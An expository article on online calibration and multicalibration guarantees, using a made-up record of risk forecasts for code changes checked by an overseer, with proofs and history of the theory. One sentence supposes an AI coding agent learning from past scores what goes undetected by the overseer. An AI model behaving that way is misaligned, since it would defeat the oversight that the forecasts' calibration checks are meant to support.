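# Adaptive outcomes and adaptive tests in online calibration guarantees

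## What does it mean for forecasts to pass a class of tests?

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 20% of the days given a 20% chance of rain, about 60% of the days given a 60% chance, and so on for every probability the forecaster uses. In *online* calibration, the forecaster gives a probability, learns the outcome, and moves on to the next case without assuming that it will resemble earlier ones. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can stay calibrated in the long run even when an adversary picks the outcomes. Later theorems extended this result from one check to large collections of checks, called tests. Each theorem covers tests of a particular kind, fixed at a particular time, and that timing could matter.

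### Ten code changes

Suppose a model reads every change that programmers submit to a shared codebase and gives the probability that the change will fail once it is live. An overseer, who may be a person or a weaker model, later checks the record. Companies already run similar systems. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores each change for the risk of a production incident. Meta uses the score to help decide whether the change can go live without a human reviewer. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify, while some trusted sources of AI-written changes get a cutoff of 50%. Meta's score is a percentile, which ranks a change against other changes. The safest 5% might fail often or hardly ever, so the score can't be checked directly for calibration. *DRS-OSS* (2025) presents an open-source tool for the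 same job and recommends using risk probabilities to route reviews. An overseer can check whether those probabilities are calibrated.

Here is a made-up record of ten rounds. The context $x_t$ is the information the model has about the change beforehand (in the table, just who wrote it), $p_t$ is the forecast, and the outcome $y_t$ is 1 if the change failed.

| Round | Written by | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast |
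|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 |
| 2 | human | 0.6 | 1 | +0.4 |
| 3 | human | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 4 | AI | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 5 | AI | 0.6 | 1 | +0.4 |
| 6 | human | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 7 | AI | 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 |
| 8 | human | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 9 | human | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 10 | AI | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The forecasts add up to 4, and four changes failed, so the average forecast matched the failure rate exactly. But two of the five changes scored at 0.2 failed (40%), and so did two of the five scored at 0.6, so the overseer could not use the scores to tell which changes were riskier. The forecasts were also too low for AI-written changes and too high for human-written ones. They averaged 44% for the five AI-written changes, three of which failed, and 36% for the five human-written changes, one of which failed.

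Ten rounds are far too few to show that a forecaster is miscalibrated. If the true chance of failure were 20% every time, two or more of five changes would still fail about a quarter of the time. The same proportions over 1,000 rounds would be much stronger evidence. Of the 500 changes scored at 0.2, 200 would have failed when the forecasts implied 100, and luck typically accounts for a gap of about 9.

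### Tests, bias and calibration

A test is a rule that gives each round a weight $w_t$, usually between −1 and 1. The bias on the test over $T$ rounds is

$$B(w)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,(y_t-p_t).$$

A positive bias means that the forecasts ran too low on the weighted rounds. The forecasts pass if the average per round, $|B(w)|/T$, is near zero, which in a theorem means below some stated $\varepsilon$. (Some papers, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) among them, subtract the other way round, which flips the sign and changes nothing else.) These are the biases for nine simple tests on the record above, each with weight 1 on the rounds described and 0 elsewhere:

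| Weight 1 on | Rounds | Failures | Sum of forecasts | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every change | 10 | 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| forecast 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| forecast 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| AI-written | 5 | 3 | 2.2 | +0.8 |
| human-written | 5 | 1 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| AI-written, forecast 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | +1.6 |
| AI-written, forecast 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| human-written, forecast 0.2 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
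| human-written, forecast 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

Calibration asks for a small bias at every forecast value $v$. The usual measure adds up the sizes of those biases, so that a forecaster cannot offset an error at 0.2 with an opposite one at 0.6:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_{v}\Big|\sum_{t:\,p_t=v}(y_t-v)\Big|.$$

In the table, the calibration error is 1 + 1 = 2, or 0.2 per round. It is also the bias on a single test, whose weights of +1 on the rounds scored at 0.2 and −1 on the rounds scored at 0.6 replace the absolute values. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, prove that calibration error always equals the largest bias on any test whose weight depends only on the forecast. With two forecast values, only four patterns of plus and minus signs are needed, so a calibrated forecaster is one that passes four tests. With forecasts in whole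 percentage points, there are 101 values and $2^{101}$ patterns, but the tests could still all be defined before the first forecast.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If the model had given 0.4 to all ten changes, its calibration error would have been zero, since 40% of them failed. But the overseer would have learned nothing about any particular change, and the forecasts would still have been too low on AI-written changes (bias +1) and too high on human-written ones (bias −1). Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026) make the same point in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, using an example in which half of all patients have sepsis, but 80% of the women and 20% of the men do.

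Multicalibration closes this gap by demanding calibration inside every group on a list $G$. A group is a function $g$ that gives each context a weight, often just 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and the error is that of the worst group:

$$\text{multicalibration error}=\max_{g\in G}\ \sum_{v}\Big|\sum_{t:\,p_t=v} g(x_t)\,(y_t-v)\Big|.$$

Suppose the three groups are all changes, AI-written changes and human-written changes. Their errors are 2, 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4, and 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the multicalibration error is the largest of these, 2.4. With four sign patterns for each group, there are twelve tests. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* also allows groups $g(x,v)$ that depend on both the context $x$ and the forecast $v$, such as all rounds on which the forecast is above some number computed from the context. These groups give forecast-dependent tests. The rule for such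 a test is fixed, but its weight in a round can't be computed until that round's forecast exists.

The choice of test class can greatly affect the measured error. Suppose the constant forecast of 0.4 is nudged to 0.401 on the four changes that failed and to 0.399 on the six that did not. No overseer would act differently, but the calibration error jumps from 0 to about 4.8, because every change scored at 0.401 failed and none scored at 0.399 did. Gopalan and Hu use an example of this kind to motivate a smoother class of tests, in which the weight may change no faster than the forecast does. The largest bias that any test in that class measures on the nudged forecasts is less than 0.01.

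### Outcomes that nobody can tell apart

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) instead compares real cases with simulated ones. The simulated cases keep the same contexts and forecasts, but each real outcome is replaced by a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability equal to the forecast. A distinguisher is an algorithm that receives either the real or the simulated cases and outputs 0 or 1. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable for a given class of distinguishers if every distinguisher in the class outputs 1 almost equally often on both.

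One distinguisher outputs 1 when a change is AI-written and fails. On the real record, it outputs 1 in three of ten rounds, a rate of 0.30. On simulated outcomes, the expected rate is 2.2/10 = 0.22. The gap of 0.08 equals the bias on the "AI-written" test (+0.8) divided by ten.

That is no accident, and the reason takes only a line or two. An outcome is either 0 or 1, so any distinguisher $f(x,p,y)$ can take the form $a(x,p)\,y+u(x,p)$, where $a$ is the difference that the outcome makes to its answer and $u$ is the rest. The real and simulated records share the same contexts and forecasts, so $u$ contributes equally to both and cancels. Simulated outcomes average $p$. What remains is $a(x,p)(y-p)$, a weight times outcome minus forecast. On a finished record, outcome indistinguishability error is therefore

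$$\max_{a}\ \Big|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a(x_t,p_t)\,(y_t-p_t)\Big|,$$

with the maximum running over the class. For the nine tests in the table above it is 0.16. For the twelve tests that make up multicalibration it is 0.24, the multicalibration error divided by ten.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues also vary what the distinguisher receives. At the first level, it receives only cases and outcomes. At the second, it also receives the forecast for each case. At the third, it can also query the forecaster about other cases, and at the fourth, it receives the forecaster's code. Multicalibration corresponds to the second level. The information a test can use is separate from when someone chooses the test, although the two are easy to confuse.

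### Who moves when

So far the record has been lying on the table, complete. The theorems concern how it comes about. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* sets out each round as four moves:

1. **Context.** The adversary picks the next case, knowing the whole record so far. The forecaster sees it.
2. **Announced distribution.** The forecaster, knowing the record and the new context, commits to the odds with which it will choose its forecast: say, an even chance of 0.2 or 0.6.
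3. **Outcome.** The adversary picks the outcome, knowing the record, the context and those odds.
4. **Drawn forecast.** Chance picks the actual number, say 0.2, and the round joins the record for everybody to see.

*Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) lists the draw before the outcome but hides its result from the adversary until the outcome is set, which is equivalent to drawing after the outcome. An adversary who saw the drawn number first could make every change scored below one half fail and every other change succeed, and then no forecaster could stay calibrated. A forecaster that never randomizes has this problem every round, because its announced distribution reveals the number.

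The "adversary" need not be malicious. It could be an AI coding agent that has learned from past scores what goes undetected, or a codebase that keeps changing. The only thing move 3 forbids is for the outcome to depend on the drawn forecast itself, but this happens in practice. In a pipeline like Meta's, a low score can exempt a change from human review, which makes a fault more likely to reach users.

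### When somebody fixes the test

The overseer's tests do not appear among the four moves. An overseer might settle a test's weights at any of several moments:

| Moment | What the weight can depend on | Example from the code record |
|---|---|---|
| Before play | a rule written in advance and applied to the context | 1 on every AI-written change |
| Before the round's forecast | the record so far and the new context | after round 7, the overseer grows suspicious and puts 1 on AI-written changes from then on |
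| As a function of the round's forecast | a rule written in advance and applied to the drawn forecast, perhaps with the context | 1 whenever the forecast is 0.2 |
| After seeing the announced distribution | the record, the context and the odds, but not the draw | 1 whenever the forecaster puts more than half its probability on 0.2 |
| After seeing the whole record | everything, outcomes included | 1 on rounds 1 and 7 |

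In the bottom row's example, rounds 1 and 7 are exactly the AI-written changes with a forecast of 0.2, so the test has the same weights as one in the earlier table and the same bias, +1.6. An overseer might have listed this test before round 1, or might have read the finished record, spotted two bad misses and written a rule to fit them. The record alone can't show which happened, and the formula for bias doesn't depend on when the test was chosen. The timing does matter for a theorem about listed tests, which applies to a class given to the forecaster before play. Showing that it also covers any of the other rows would need a further argument.

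### Three things called "adaptive"

The literature uses one word for at least three kinds of reaction, sometimes inside the same paper.

An *adaptive adversary* reacts to the forecaster, while an oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance, though it may know the forecaster's algorithm. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, present their results for an oblivious adversary and note that the analysis also applies to an adversary that sets each outcome's probability after seeing the history.

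Huang and colleagues call an algorithm adaptive if its error shrinks when the data happen to be easy, without anyone telling it so. In their May 2026 paper, the calibration error without groups grows like $\sqrt{T}$ if the chance of failure never changes, like $\sqrt{JT}$ if it stays constant within each of $J$ stretches, and like $T^{2/3}$ at worst. Over a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is 1,000 for a stable chance, 2,000 for four stretches and 10,000 for the worst case. In a sequel for forecasts over more than two possible outcomes, *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration*, Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026) prove that their algorithm adapts to hidden structure in the data against every adaptive adversary. In that theorem, "adaptive" describes both the algorithm and the adversary, but not the tests, because the groups form a finite family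 that the forecaster knows from the start.

An *adaptive test* has weights that respond to what the forecaster did. The nearest established use of "adaptive" comes from statistics. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) studies an analyst who asks many questions of the same data and chooses each one in light of earlier answers. One example is a Kaggle prediction contest, where entrants see their scores on a test set, adjust their models and submit again. When the organizers finally score the entries on unused data, the earlier scores often prove too optimistic. This setting has no adversary and no sequence of forecasts. The questions adapt to fixed data, whereas an adaptive adversary changes the data while the questions stay fixed.

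## How can a forecaster pass every listed test when an adversary picks the outcomes?

As long as the tests stay fixed, an adversary that reacts to everything before the draw can't keep a forecaster from passing them. The forecaster needs the list of tests in advance, enough rounds, and a way to randomize. The theorem involves three choices, and their order matters:

1. Somebody writes down a list of $N$ tests. Each one is a rule $a(x,p)$ that turns a context and a forecast into a weight between −1 and 1.
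2. The forecaster's designer, who has the list and knows the number of rounds $T$, chooses an algorithm.
3. The adversary, who knows both the list and the algorithm, plays against it and reacts to the record as it grows.

Whatever the adversary does,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a}\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}a(x_t,p_t)\,(y_t-p_t)\Big|\Big]\ \le\ 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N)}{T}}+\frac1m .$$

The forecasts here are multiples of $1/m$, and the last term is a rounding error that shrinks as $m$ grows. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the random draws.

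So for every list of tests there is an algorithm that works against every adversary, though a different list may need a different algorithm. The maximum over tests is inside the expectation, so the bound covers all $N$ tests in the same run. An overseer can therefore read the finished record, pick whichever *listed* test looks worst, and still rely on the bound.

The October 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues on forecasts with more than two possible outcomes uses the same order. The algorithm takes a "known finite, nonempty family" of groups as an input, and the outcome may depend on anything settled before the draw, "but not on the fresh sample". The error is smaller when the outcome probabilities stay close to some simple set, such as the mixtures of a few fixed distributions. An analyst may choose that set after play, but the groups must be given before play starts.

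### One round of the algorithm

In their tutorial at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Collina and colleagues give an algorithm for passing listed tests. It uses a *no-regret learner*, a general tool for choosing repeatedly among fixed options. After each round, the learner is given as input the gain that each option would have brought. Its regret is the amount by which its total gain falls short of the best single option's total, and "no-regret" means that the regret per round shrinks toward zero.

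Here the options are the listed tests, along with the negative of each one, so that forecasts can't escape by being too high instead of too low. A test's gain in a round is whatever that round adds to its bias. The tutorial describes the learner as a hater who bets on the forecaster's failure, and the forecaster's job is to leave the hater nothing to win. Each round goes like this:

1. The learner divides its bet among the $2N$ entries. Call the share on test $a$ in this round $\lambda_t(a)$. Tests with a large bias so far get large shares.
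2. Once the context arrives, the forecaster merges all the tests into one combined test, $h_t(p)=\sum_a \lambda_t(a)\,a(x_t,p)$.
3. The forecaster looks for the distribution over forecasts that makes the expected value of $h_t(p)(y-p)$ as small as possible under the worse of the two outcomes. This is a linear program, and a small one: it has one unknown for each forecast on the grid and one constraint for each outcome.
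4. The forecaster announces that distribution, the adversary fixes the outcome, and chance draws the forecast.
5. Every test receives its gain, $a(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)$, and the learner updates the shares.

A common update rule, known as Hedge or exponential weights, multiplies each test's share by $e^{\eta\,\cdot\,\text{gain}}$ and rescales the shares to add up to 1. The number $\eta$ sets how strongly gains change the shares. Under this rule, a test's share is always proportional to $e^{\eta B}$, where $B$ is the bias on that test so far.

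The learner's total gain comes close to the largest bias on the list because of the no-regret property. If the forecaster keeps that total from rising much above zero, the largest bias must also stay small.

### Why the forecaster can hold the expected gain at zero

Suppose for a moment that the adversary had to go first and reveal the chance $\mu$ that this code change will fail. The forecaster could simply announce $\mu$. Every test multiplies the same quantity, outcome minus forecast, and that quantity now averages zero. The expected gain is therefore zero for every test, however the learner has divided its bet. (On a grid, rounding $\mu$ to the nearest forecast leaves a small error.)

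The forecaster actually goes first, without knowing $\mu$. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, applies to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, each side has finitely many moves, and both may randomize. It shows that a player who commits to a distribution first can guarantee as much as one who replies to the opponent's distribution. Since the forecaster could keep the expected gain at zero by replying to $\mu$, some distribution must also keep it at zero when announced first.

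Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, points out how odd it looks to infer "one strategy is a good reply to them all" from "every strategy has a good reply". This inference is generally a fallacy, since every child has a mother but nobody is the mother of every child. It is valid here because each side has finitely many moves and can randomize, and it can fail if either condition is missing.

With outcomes of 0 and 1, the distribution is easy to find without the theorem. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Online Multivalid Learning*, give an explicit rule for groups and ranges of forecasts. The same idea works for any list, and there are three cases:

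- If $h_t(1)\ge 0$, forecast 1. The outcome can't exceed 1, so the gain can't be positive.
- If $h_t(0)\le 0$, forecast 0. The outcome can't fall below 0, so again the gain can't be positive.
- Otherwise $h_t$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must change sign between two neighbouring forecasts $p<p'$. Announce $p$ with probability $q$ and $p'$ with probability $1-q$, choosing $q$ so that $q\,h_t(p)+(1-q)\,h_t(p')=0$. The outcome then cancels, and the expected gain is $q\,h_t(p)(p'-p)$, which is at most $1/m$.

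The forecaster randomizes only in the third case, and only between two adjacent numbers, such as 0.49 and 0.50. An overseer would hardly notice the difference, but without this randomness an adversary could defeat the forecaster.

### Four rounds by hand

This example uses two tests. "Low" has weight 1 when the forecast is below 0.5, and "high" has weight 1 when it is 0.5 or more. The learner has four options: these two tests and their negatives. Forecasts are multiples of 0.1, and the outcomes come from the first four code changes in the earlier record, which were two failures followed by two successes. To keep the arithmetic simple, each share is proportional to $2^{B}$, so one extra unit of bias doubles it. If several forecasts would keep the gain at or below zero, the forecaster picks the one nearest 0.5.

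| Round | Bias so far (low, high) | Combined test (low, high) | Announced distribution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 for certain | 1 |
| 2 | 0, +0.5 | 0, +0.17 | 0.4 for certain | 1 |
| 3 | +0.6, +0.5 | +0.20, +0.16 | 1 for certain | 0 |
| 4 | +0.6, −0.5 | +0.20, −0.16 | 0.4 (45%) or 0.5 (55%) | 0 |

In round 1 all four shares are equal, so each test cancels its own negative and any forecast works. The change fails, giving "high" a bias of +0.5. The learner then shifts toward "high", so in round 2 the forecaster forecasts just below the line, where the combined test is still zero. The change in round 2 also fails.

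By round 3, the forecasts have been too low on both tests. Any forecast below 1 would give the learner a positive expected gain if the change failed, so the forecaster must forecast 1. The change succeeds, the bias on "high" drops by 1, and the learner loses about 0.16 on its combined bet.

By round 4, the low forecasts have been too low and the high ones too high. The forecaster mixes 0.4 and 0.5 so that the two sides of the combined test cancel, at about 0.09 each. The learner's expected gain is 0.09 × 0.1, or 0.009, whether or not the change fails. On a grid of hundredths it would be 0.0009. If the draw gives 0.4 and the change succeeds, the biases end at +0.2 and −0.5. With the same outcome, a draw of 0.5 would have left them at +0.6 and −1.0, so a single round can still go badly because the forecaster controls only the average.

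A forecast of certain failure in round 3 is a strange thing to tell an overseer. It came entirely from past bias, without a glance at the code. The theorem limits bias on the listed tests and doesn't otherwise require accuracy, but the designer can get accuracy by listing another test. Say an existing model gives the probability $M(x)$. As Collina and colleagues point out, matching that model's accuracy takes just one more test, with weight $M(x)-p$. The algebra is short:

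$$\sum_t (M_t-y_t)^2-\sum_t (p_t-y_t)^2=\sum_t (M_t-p_t)^2-2\sum_t (M_t-p_t)(y_t-p_t).$$

The last sum is the bias on the new test. If it is near zero, the forecasts' squared error is no larger than the model's, and it is smaller wherever the forecasts differ much from the model's predictions.

### Where the list enters the proof

The four rounds also show why the method works. The sum of $2^{B}$ over the four options starts at 4, then goes to 4.12, 4.30, 4.30 and 4.14. If the bias on any one test had reached 3, that test alone would have contributed 8, so no bias can become large while the total barely grows.

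For the general proof, let $B_t(a)$ be the bias on test $a$ after $t$ rounds, and let $W_t=\sum_a e^{\eta B_t(a)}$, where the sum runs over all $2N$ entries. Gupta and colleagues use a similar sum in place of the worst bias.

At the start every bias is 0, so $W_0=2N$.

In each round, a gain $g$ multiplies a test's term by $e^{\eta g}$, which is at most $1+\eta g+\eta^2$ when $\eta$ is at most 1. Because the shares are proportional to the terms, summing over tests shows that $W$ grows by a factor of at most $1+\eta\,(\text{combined gain})+\eta^2$. The forecaster keeps the expected combined gain to at most $1/m$, so the expected factor is at most $1+\eta/m+\eta^2$.

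After $T$ rounds, the expected value of $W_T$ is at most $2N\,e^{T(\eta/m+\eta^2)}$. One term can't exceed the whole sum, so $e^{\eta\,\cdot\,\text{worst bias}}\le W_T$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{worst bias}]\ \le\ \frac{\ln(2N)}{\eta}+\eta T+\frac{T}{m}.$$

As $\eta$ increases, one of the first two terms grows and the other shrinks, and they are equal at $\eta=\sqrt{\ln(2N)/T}$. Dividing by $T$ then gives the bound in the theorem. Published constants depend on how tightly each proof bounds the exponential. Gupta and colleagues have $2\sqrt2$ in place of 2, and *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (Lee, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) has 4.

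The length of the list affects only the starting value, $W_0=2N$. Each test needs its own term in the sum because the learner must be able to bet on it. Doubling the list doubles $W_0$ but adds only $\ln 2$, about 0.7, to its logarithm.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, show that the argument doesn't depend on exponential weights. For any listed test,

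$$\text{bias}=\underbrace{(\text{test's gain}-\text{learner's gain})}_{\text{regret}}+\underbrace{\text{learner's gain}}_{\text{rounding error at most}} ,$$

where every gain is a total over all rounds, averaged over the forecaster's draws. So the bias never exceeds the learner's regret plus the rounding error, whichever no-regret learner the designer plugs in. Some learners can handle infinitely many options. Farina and Perdomo's example is a list of all polynomials in the context and forecast up to some degree, with a cap on the size of the coefficients. The list can be infinite, then, but it still has to define the learner's options before play.

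### What a longer list costs

Ignoring constants, the average bias is about $\sqrt{\ln N/T}$. Over 10,000 rounds, that is 0.026 for 1,000 tests and 0.037 for a million, so a list a thousand times longer raises the error by about 40%. With the proof's constant included and the negatives of the tests counted, the average biases are 0.055 and 0.076. Reaching an average bias of 0.01 takes roughly 69,000 rounds for 1,000 tests and 138,000 for a million, again without constants.

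Computing time grows much faster, because the plain version of the algorithm updates every test in every round. Gupta and colleagues reduce the time by updating only the groups that contain the current case. They also show that if no case belongs to more than $d$ groups, $\ln d$ can replace the logarithm of the number of groups in the error.

A more serious limitation is that the bound averages over *all* rounds, including those on which a test has weight 0. Suppose AI-written changes make up 100 of 10,000 rounds. An average bias of 0.026 would allow a total bias of 260, but 100 forecasts can produce at most 100, so the bound guarantees nothing for that group. Over a million rounds, the group has 10,000 members and the allowed total is about 2,600, so its forecasts could still be off by 26 percentage points on average. The actual bias may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee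 it. Gupta and colleagues build this limitation into their definition of multicalibration by allowing more error on smaller sets of rounds.

Full calibration requires a much longer list of tests than checking each forecast value separately. With forecasts in whole percentage points, checking the 101 values separately takes 202 tests, including negatives, and the formula gives 0.023 for the worst value. Calibration error takes $2^{101}$ tests. The logarithm of that number is 70, and the formula gives 0.084. A finer grid would lengthen the list, and a coarser one would increase the rounding error. This trade-off leads to the $T^{2/3}$ rates for total calibration error.

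### Why an adversary that reacts costs nothing extra

The proof holds however the adversary chooses outcomes. In every round, the announced distribution keeps the expected gain to at most $1/m$ under both outcomes, so this limit applies even if the adversary has studied the whole record before choosing. The learner's regret bound also holds for any sequence of gains, including one that depends on the learner's earlier shares.

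Gupta and colleagues define an adversary as a rule that turns the record so far into probabilities for the next case and its outcome. Lee and colleagues let the adversary see the forecaster's announced distribution before choosing the outcome. This makes no real difference, because an adversary who knows the algorithm and the record can work out the distribution anyway. But the forecaster's draw from that distribution must stay hidden until the outcome is chosen, because the proof averages over the draw while holding the outcome fixed.

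The bound above applies to the average over possible runs, but an overseer sees only one run, and luck in the draws can make it worse than average. In each round, the gap between the actual gain and its expected value averages zero, given everything that came before. Azuma's inequality therefore limits how far the sum of these gaps is likely to drift from zero, even if the adversary changes their size from round to round. For a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$, Gupta and colleagues double the constant and replace $\ln(2N)$ with $\ln(2N/\delta)$. With 1,000 tests and a 1% chance of failure, the logarithm rises from 7.6 to 12.2.

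Much of the error allowed by the bound would remain without an adversary. Suppose every outcome is a fair coin toss, and the forecaster knows this and always says 0.5. The forecasts are then tested against 1,000 random patterns of +1 and −1 weights, all drawn before the first toss. Over 10,000 rounds, the average bias on any one test is typically around 0.005, but the worst of the thousand will show about 0.017 by chance. With a million such tests, the worst will show about 0.025. Even though the forecasts are the true probabilities, these worst biases are only modestly below the formula's values of 0.026 and 0.037. The $\sqrt{\ln N/T}$ rate therefore comes mostly from the large biases that arise by chance when there are many tests, and an adversary changes only the constant.

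### How the method developed

Foster and Vohra wrote up their calibration result in 1991 but took seven years to get it published. Hart recalls many rejections on the ground that the result "cannot be true". In 1995, Hart found a short proof by treating the entire contest as a single game and applying the minimax theorem once. His write-up shows that 1,000 rounds are enough for an average calibration error of 10%.

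That proof shows only that a suitable forecaster exists. In the single game, a strategy specifies a forecast for every possible history. With just two allowed forecasts and ten rounds, there are 349,525 histories, and so $2^{349{,}525}$ strategies to randomize over. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine made the problem manageable in 1999 by applying the minimax theorem to one round at a time.

Gupta and colleagues extended the round-by-round argument to cases with contexts and overlapping groups. Fudenberg and Levine had tracked squared errors, which would have made the bound grow with a power of the number of groups. Gupta and colleagues used exponentials instead, so their bound grows only with the logarithm of that number. An efficient algorithm that Dean Foster and Sham Kakade published in 2006, for a weaker guarantee without calibration at each forecast value, has an error of order $\sqrt{N/T}$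 for $N$ groups and $T$ rounds. For 1,000 groups and 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{N/T}$ is 0.32, while $\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$ is 0.026. A May 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues credits Gupta and colleagues with the first efficient algorithm for online multicalibration whose error grows only logarithmically.

Lee and colleagues then generalized the argument beyond forecasting. In their framework, a player faces $d$ kinds of loss at once and tries to keep the largest total small, while an adversary may change the game every round. The benchmark is what the player could achieve in each round if the adversary had to move first. Over $T$ rounds, the player's excess over this benchmark is at most $4\sqrt{T\ln d}$ when losses lie between −1 and 1. Multicalibration is the special case with one loss for each combination of group, range of forecasts and sign. Its benchmark is almost zero because a player who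 moves second can forecast the outcome's true probability with almost no bias.

Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Scope of Multicalibration*, apply the framework to forecasts of quantiles and other statistics besides averages. Huang and colleagues (October 2026) combine it with a different update rule so that the error shrinks on easier data. Farina and Perdomo's version can also handle outcomes that arrive late, as they would if a faulty code change took weeks to cause an incident. The designer replaces the no-regret learner with one built for delayed feedback and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

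## May a test change in response to earlier forecasts?

A test may change in response to earlier forecasts, provided that the forecaster knows each round's weight before making that round's forecast. The theorem on listed tests doesn't require an overseer to settle every weight before play, because the list contains rules, and a rule can calculate the next weight from the record of earlier rounds. Other theorems let the tester choose each weight during play without following a preset rule.

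### Rules that use the record

Suppose that before round 1 of the ten code changes, the overseer writes down a rule that gives weight 0 until two AI-written changes have failed after a forecast of 0.2, and weight 1 to every AI-written change after that. In the made-up record, those two failures occur in rounds 1 and 7. The only later AI-written change is in round 10. The model gave it a forecast of 0.6 and it did not fail, so the bias is −0.6. The weights depend on the forecasts, so this is an adaptive test. It is also a single rule written before play, and it takes up one place on the list.

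The proof in the last section already covers this rule. By round 8 the forecaster knows everything about rounds 1 to 7, so the designer can copy that record into the context. A rule that used both the record and the context then uses only the context, and the theorem puts no restriction on contexts. A thousand reactive rules weaken the guarantee no more than a thousand fixed groups do. The same copying would work in the October 2026 theorem of Huang and colleagues.

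*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) makes the copying unnecessary by defining a test, which it calls an event, as any function of the record so far, the context and the current forecast, with values between 0 and 1. Its bound is also kinder to small groups. For $N$ tests over $T$ rounds, the expected bias on a test with weight 1 in $n$ rounds and 0 elsewhere is, leaving out constants, at most

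$$\ln(2NT)+\sqrt{n\,\ln(2NT)}.$$

With a million rounds and 1,000 tests on the list, the earlier bound allows the forecasts for the group of 10,000 AI-written changes to be off by 26 percentage points on average, and this one allows about 5. Both figures leave out the bounds' constants.

No list can include every reactive rule and still give a useful bound. Even with only ten rounds, no contexts, and rules that respond only to past outcomes, there are 1,023 possible histories that could precede a round. A rule may choose weight 0 or 1 after each history, which makes $2^{1023}$ rules. A list that long gives a bound of about 17 on the average bias, which can't exceed 1 anyway. Adding rounds makes the bound worse, because each extra round roughly doubles the number of histories.

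### Lehrer's theorem

Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, works out how long the list can get if the forecaster has forever. An inspector checks forecasts of finitely many possible outcomes, using what Lehrer calls checking rules. After every possible history of outcomes, a checking rule picks the event to check next, such as rain or fog. It can also skip the round, or compare the event with only some of the other outcomes. The forecaster passes if the average gap between forecasts and outcomes tends to zero over the rounds on which the rule is active. (A rule that is active only finitely often counts as passed.)

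In Lehrer's main theorem, the inspector draws one rule at random from a distribution that the forecaster knows. Lehrer proves that the forecaster has a scheme that passes with probability 1, whatever the outcomes are, without knowing which rule the inspector drew.

It follows that one forecasting scheme can pass all of an inspector's rules if they are countable, meaning that they can be numbered first, second, third and so on. The rules can be given probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a scheme that passes with probability 1 can't fail any rule that has a positive probability. The rules that a computer program can carry out are countable, because every program is a finite text. One scheme can therefore pass all of them, although Lehrer notes that no program could carry out that scheme.

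So far the rules react only to outcomes. In the closing remarks, Lehrer extends the theorem to rules that also react to all the past forecasts. The proof hardly changes, since it requires only that past information settle each rule's next check before the forecaster moves. (Rules that use the current forecast need a different, randomized method.)

The proof also works by correcting past errors. Lehrer turns each rule into a small game between the forecaster and nature. Neither side has an advantage, because if the two swapped choices, they would swap winnings. Adding such games together with any weights gives another game of the same kind, so the forecaster can always avoid an expected loss in the combined game. The weight on each game is its rule's average error so far, divided by one more than the number of rounds on which the rule has been active. Playing the combined game this way makes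 the new errors offset the old ones on balance, and a theorem that extends David Blackwell's work on repeated games then shows that the average errors go to zero.

In Lehrer's worked example, with three outcomes and four rules, the combined game in the second round is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 1/24, so the forecaster gives each outcome a probability of one third. With only two outcomes there is no such cycle, and the method gives a forecast of 0 or 1 unless the combined game is zero everywhere. In both cases the forecast isn't drawn at random, so nature may see it before choosing the outcome. The theorem gives no rate, so an overseer with 10,000 rounds can't use it to bound the remaining errors.

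Lehrer also proves that no countable list can replace the full set of checking rules. Oakes had shown in 1985 that every forecasting scheme fails some rule on some sequence of outcomes. So even a forecaster who passes every rule on a countable list, whatever the sequence, sometimes fails a rule outside the list. This is consistent with Lehrer's result that every countable list has a forecaster who passes it, because the forecaster is chosen after the list and the rule he fails is chosen after the forecaster.

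### A tester who makes it up along the way

An overseer who chooses weights by hunch has no rule to put on a list. But suppose the overseer writes down the weight for each round before it begins, and that weight becomes part of the context. The list then needs only one rule, which is to use the written weight. This rule is fixed before play, even though the overseer can choose each weight freely. By the theorem from the last section, applied to this one rule, the average bias over 10,000 rounds stays below about 0.017 plus the rounding error.

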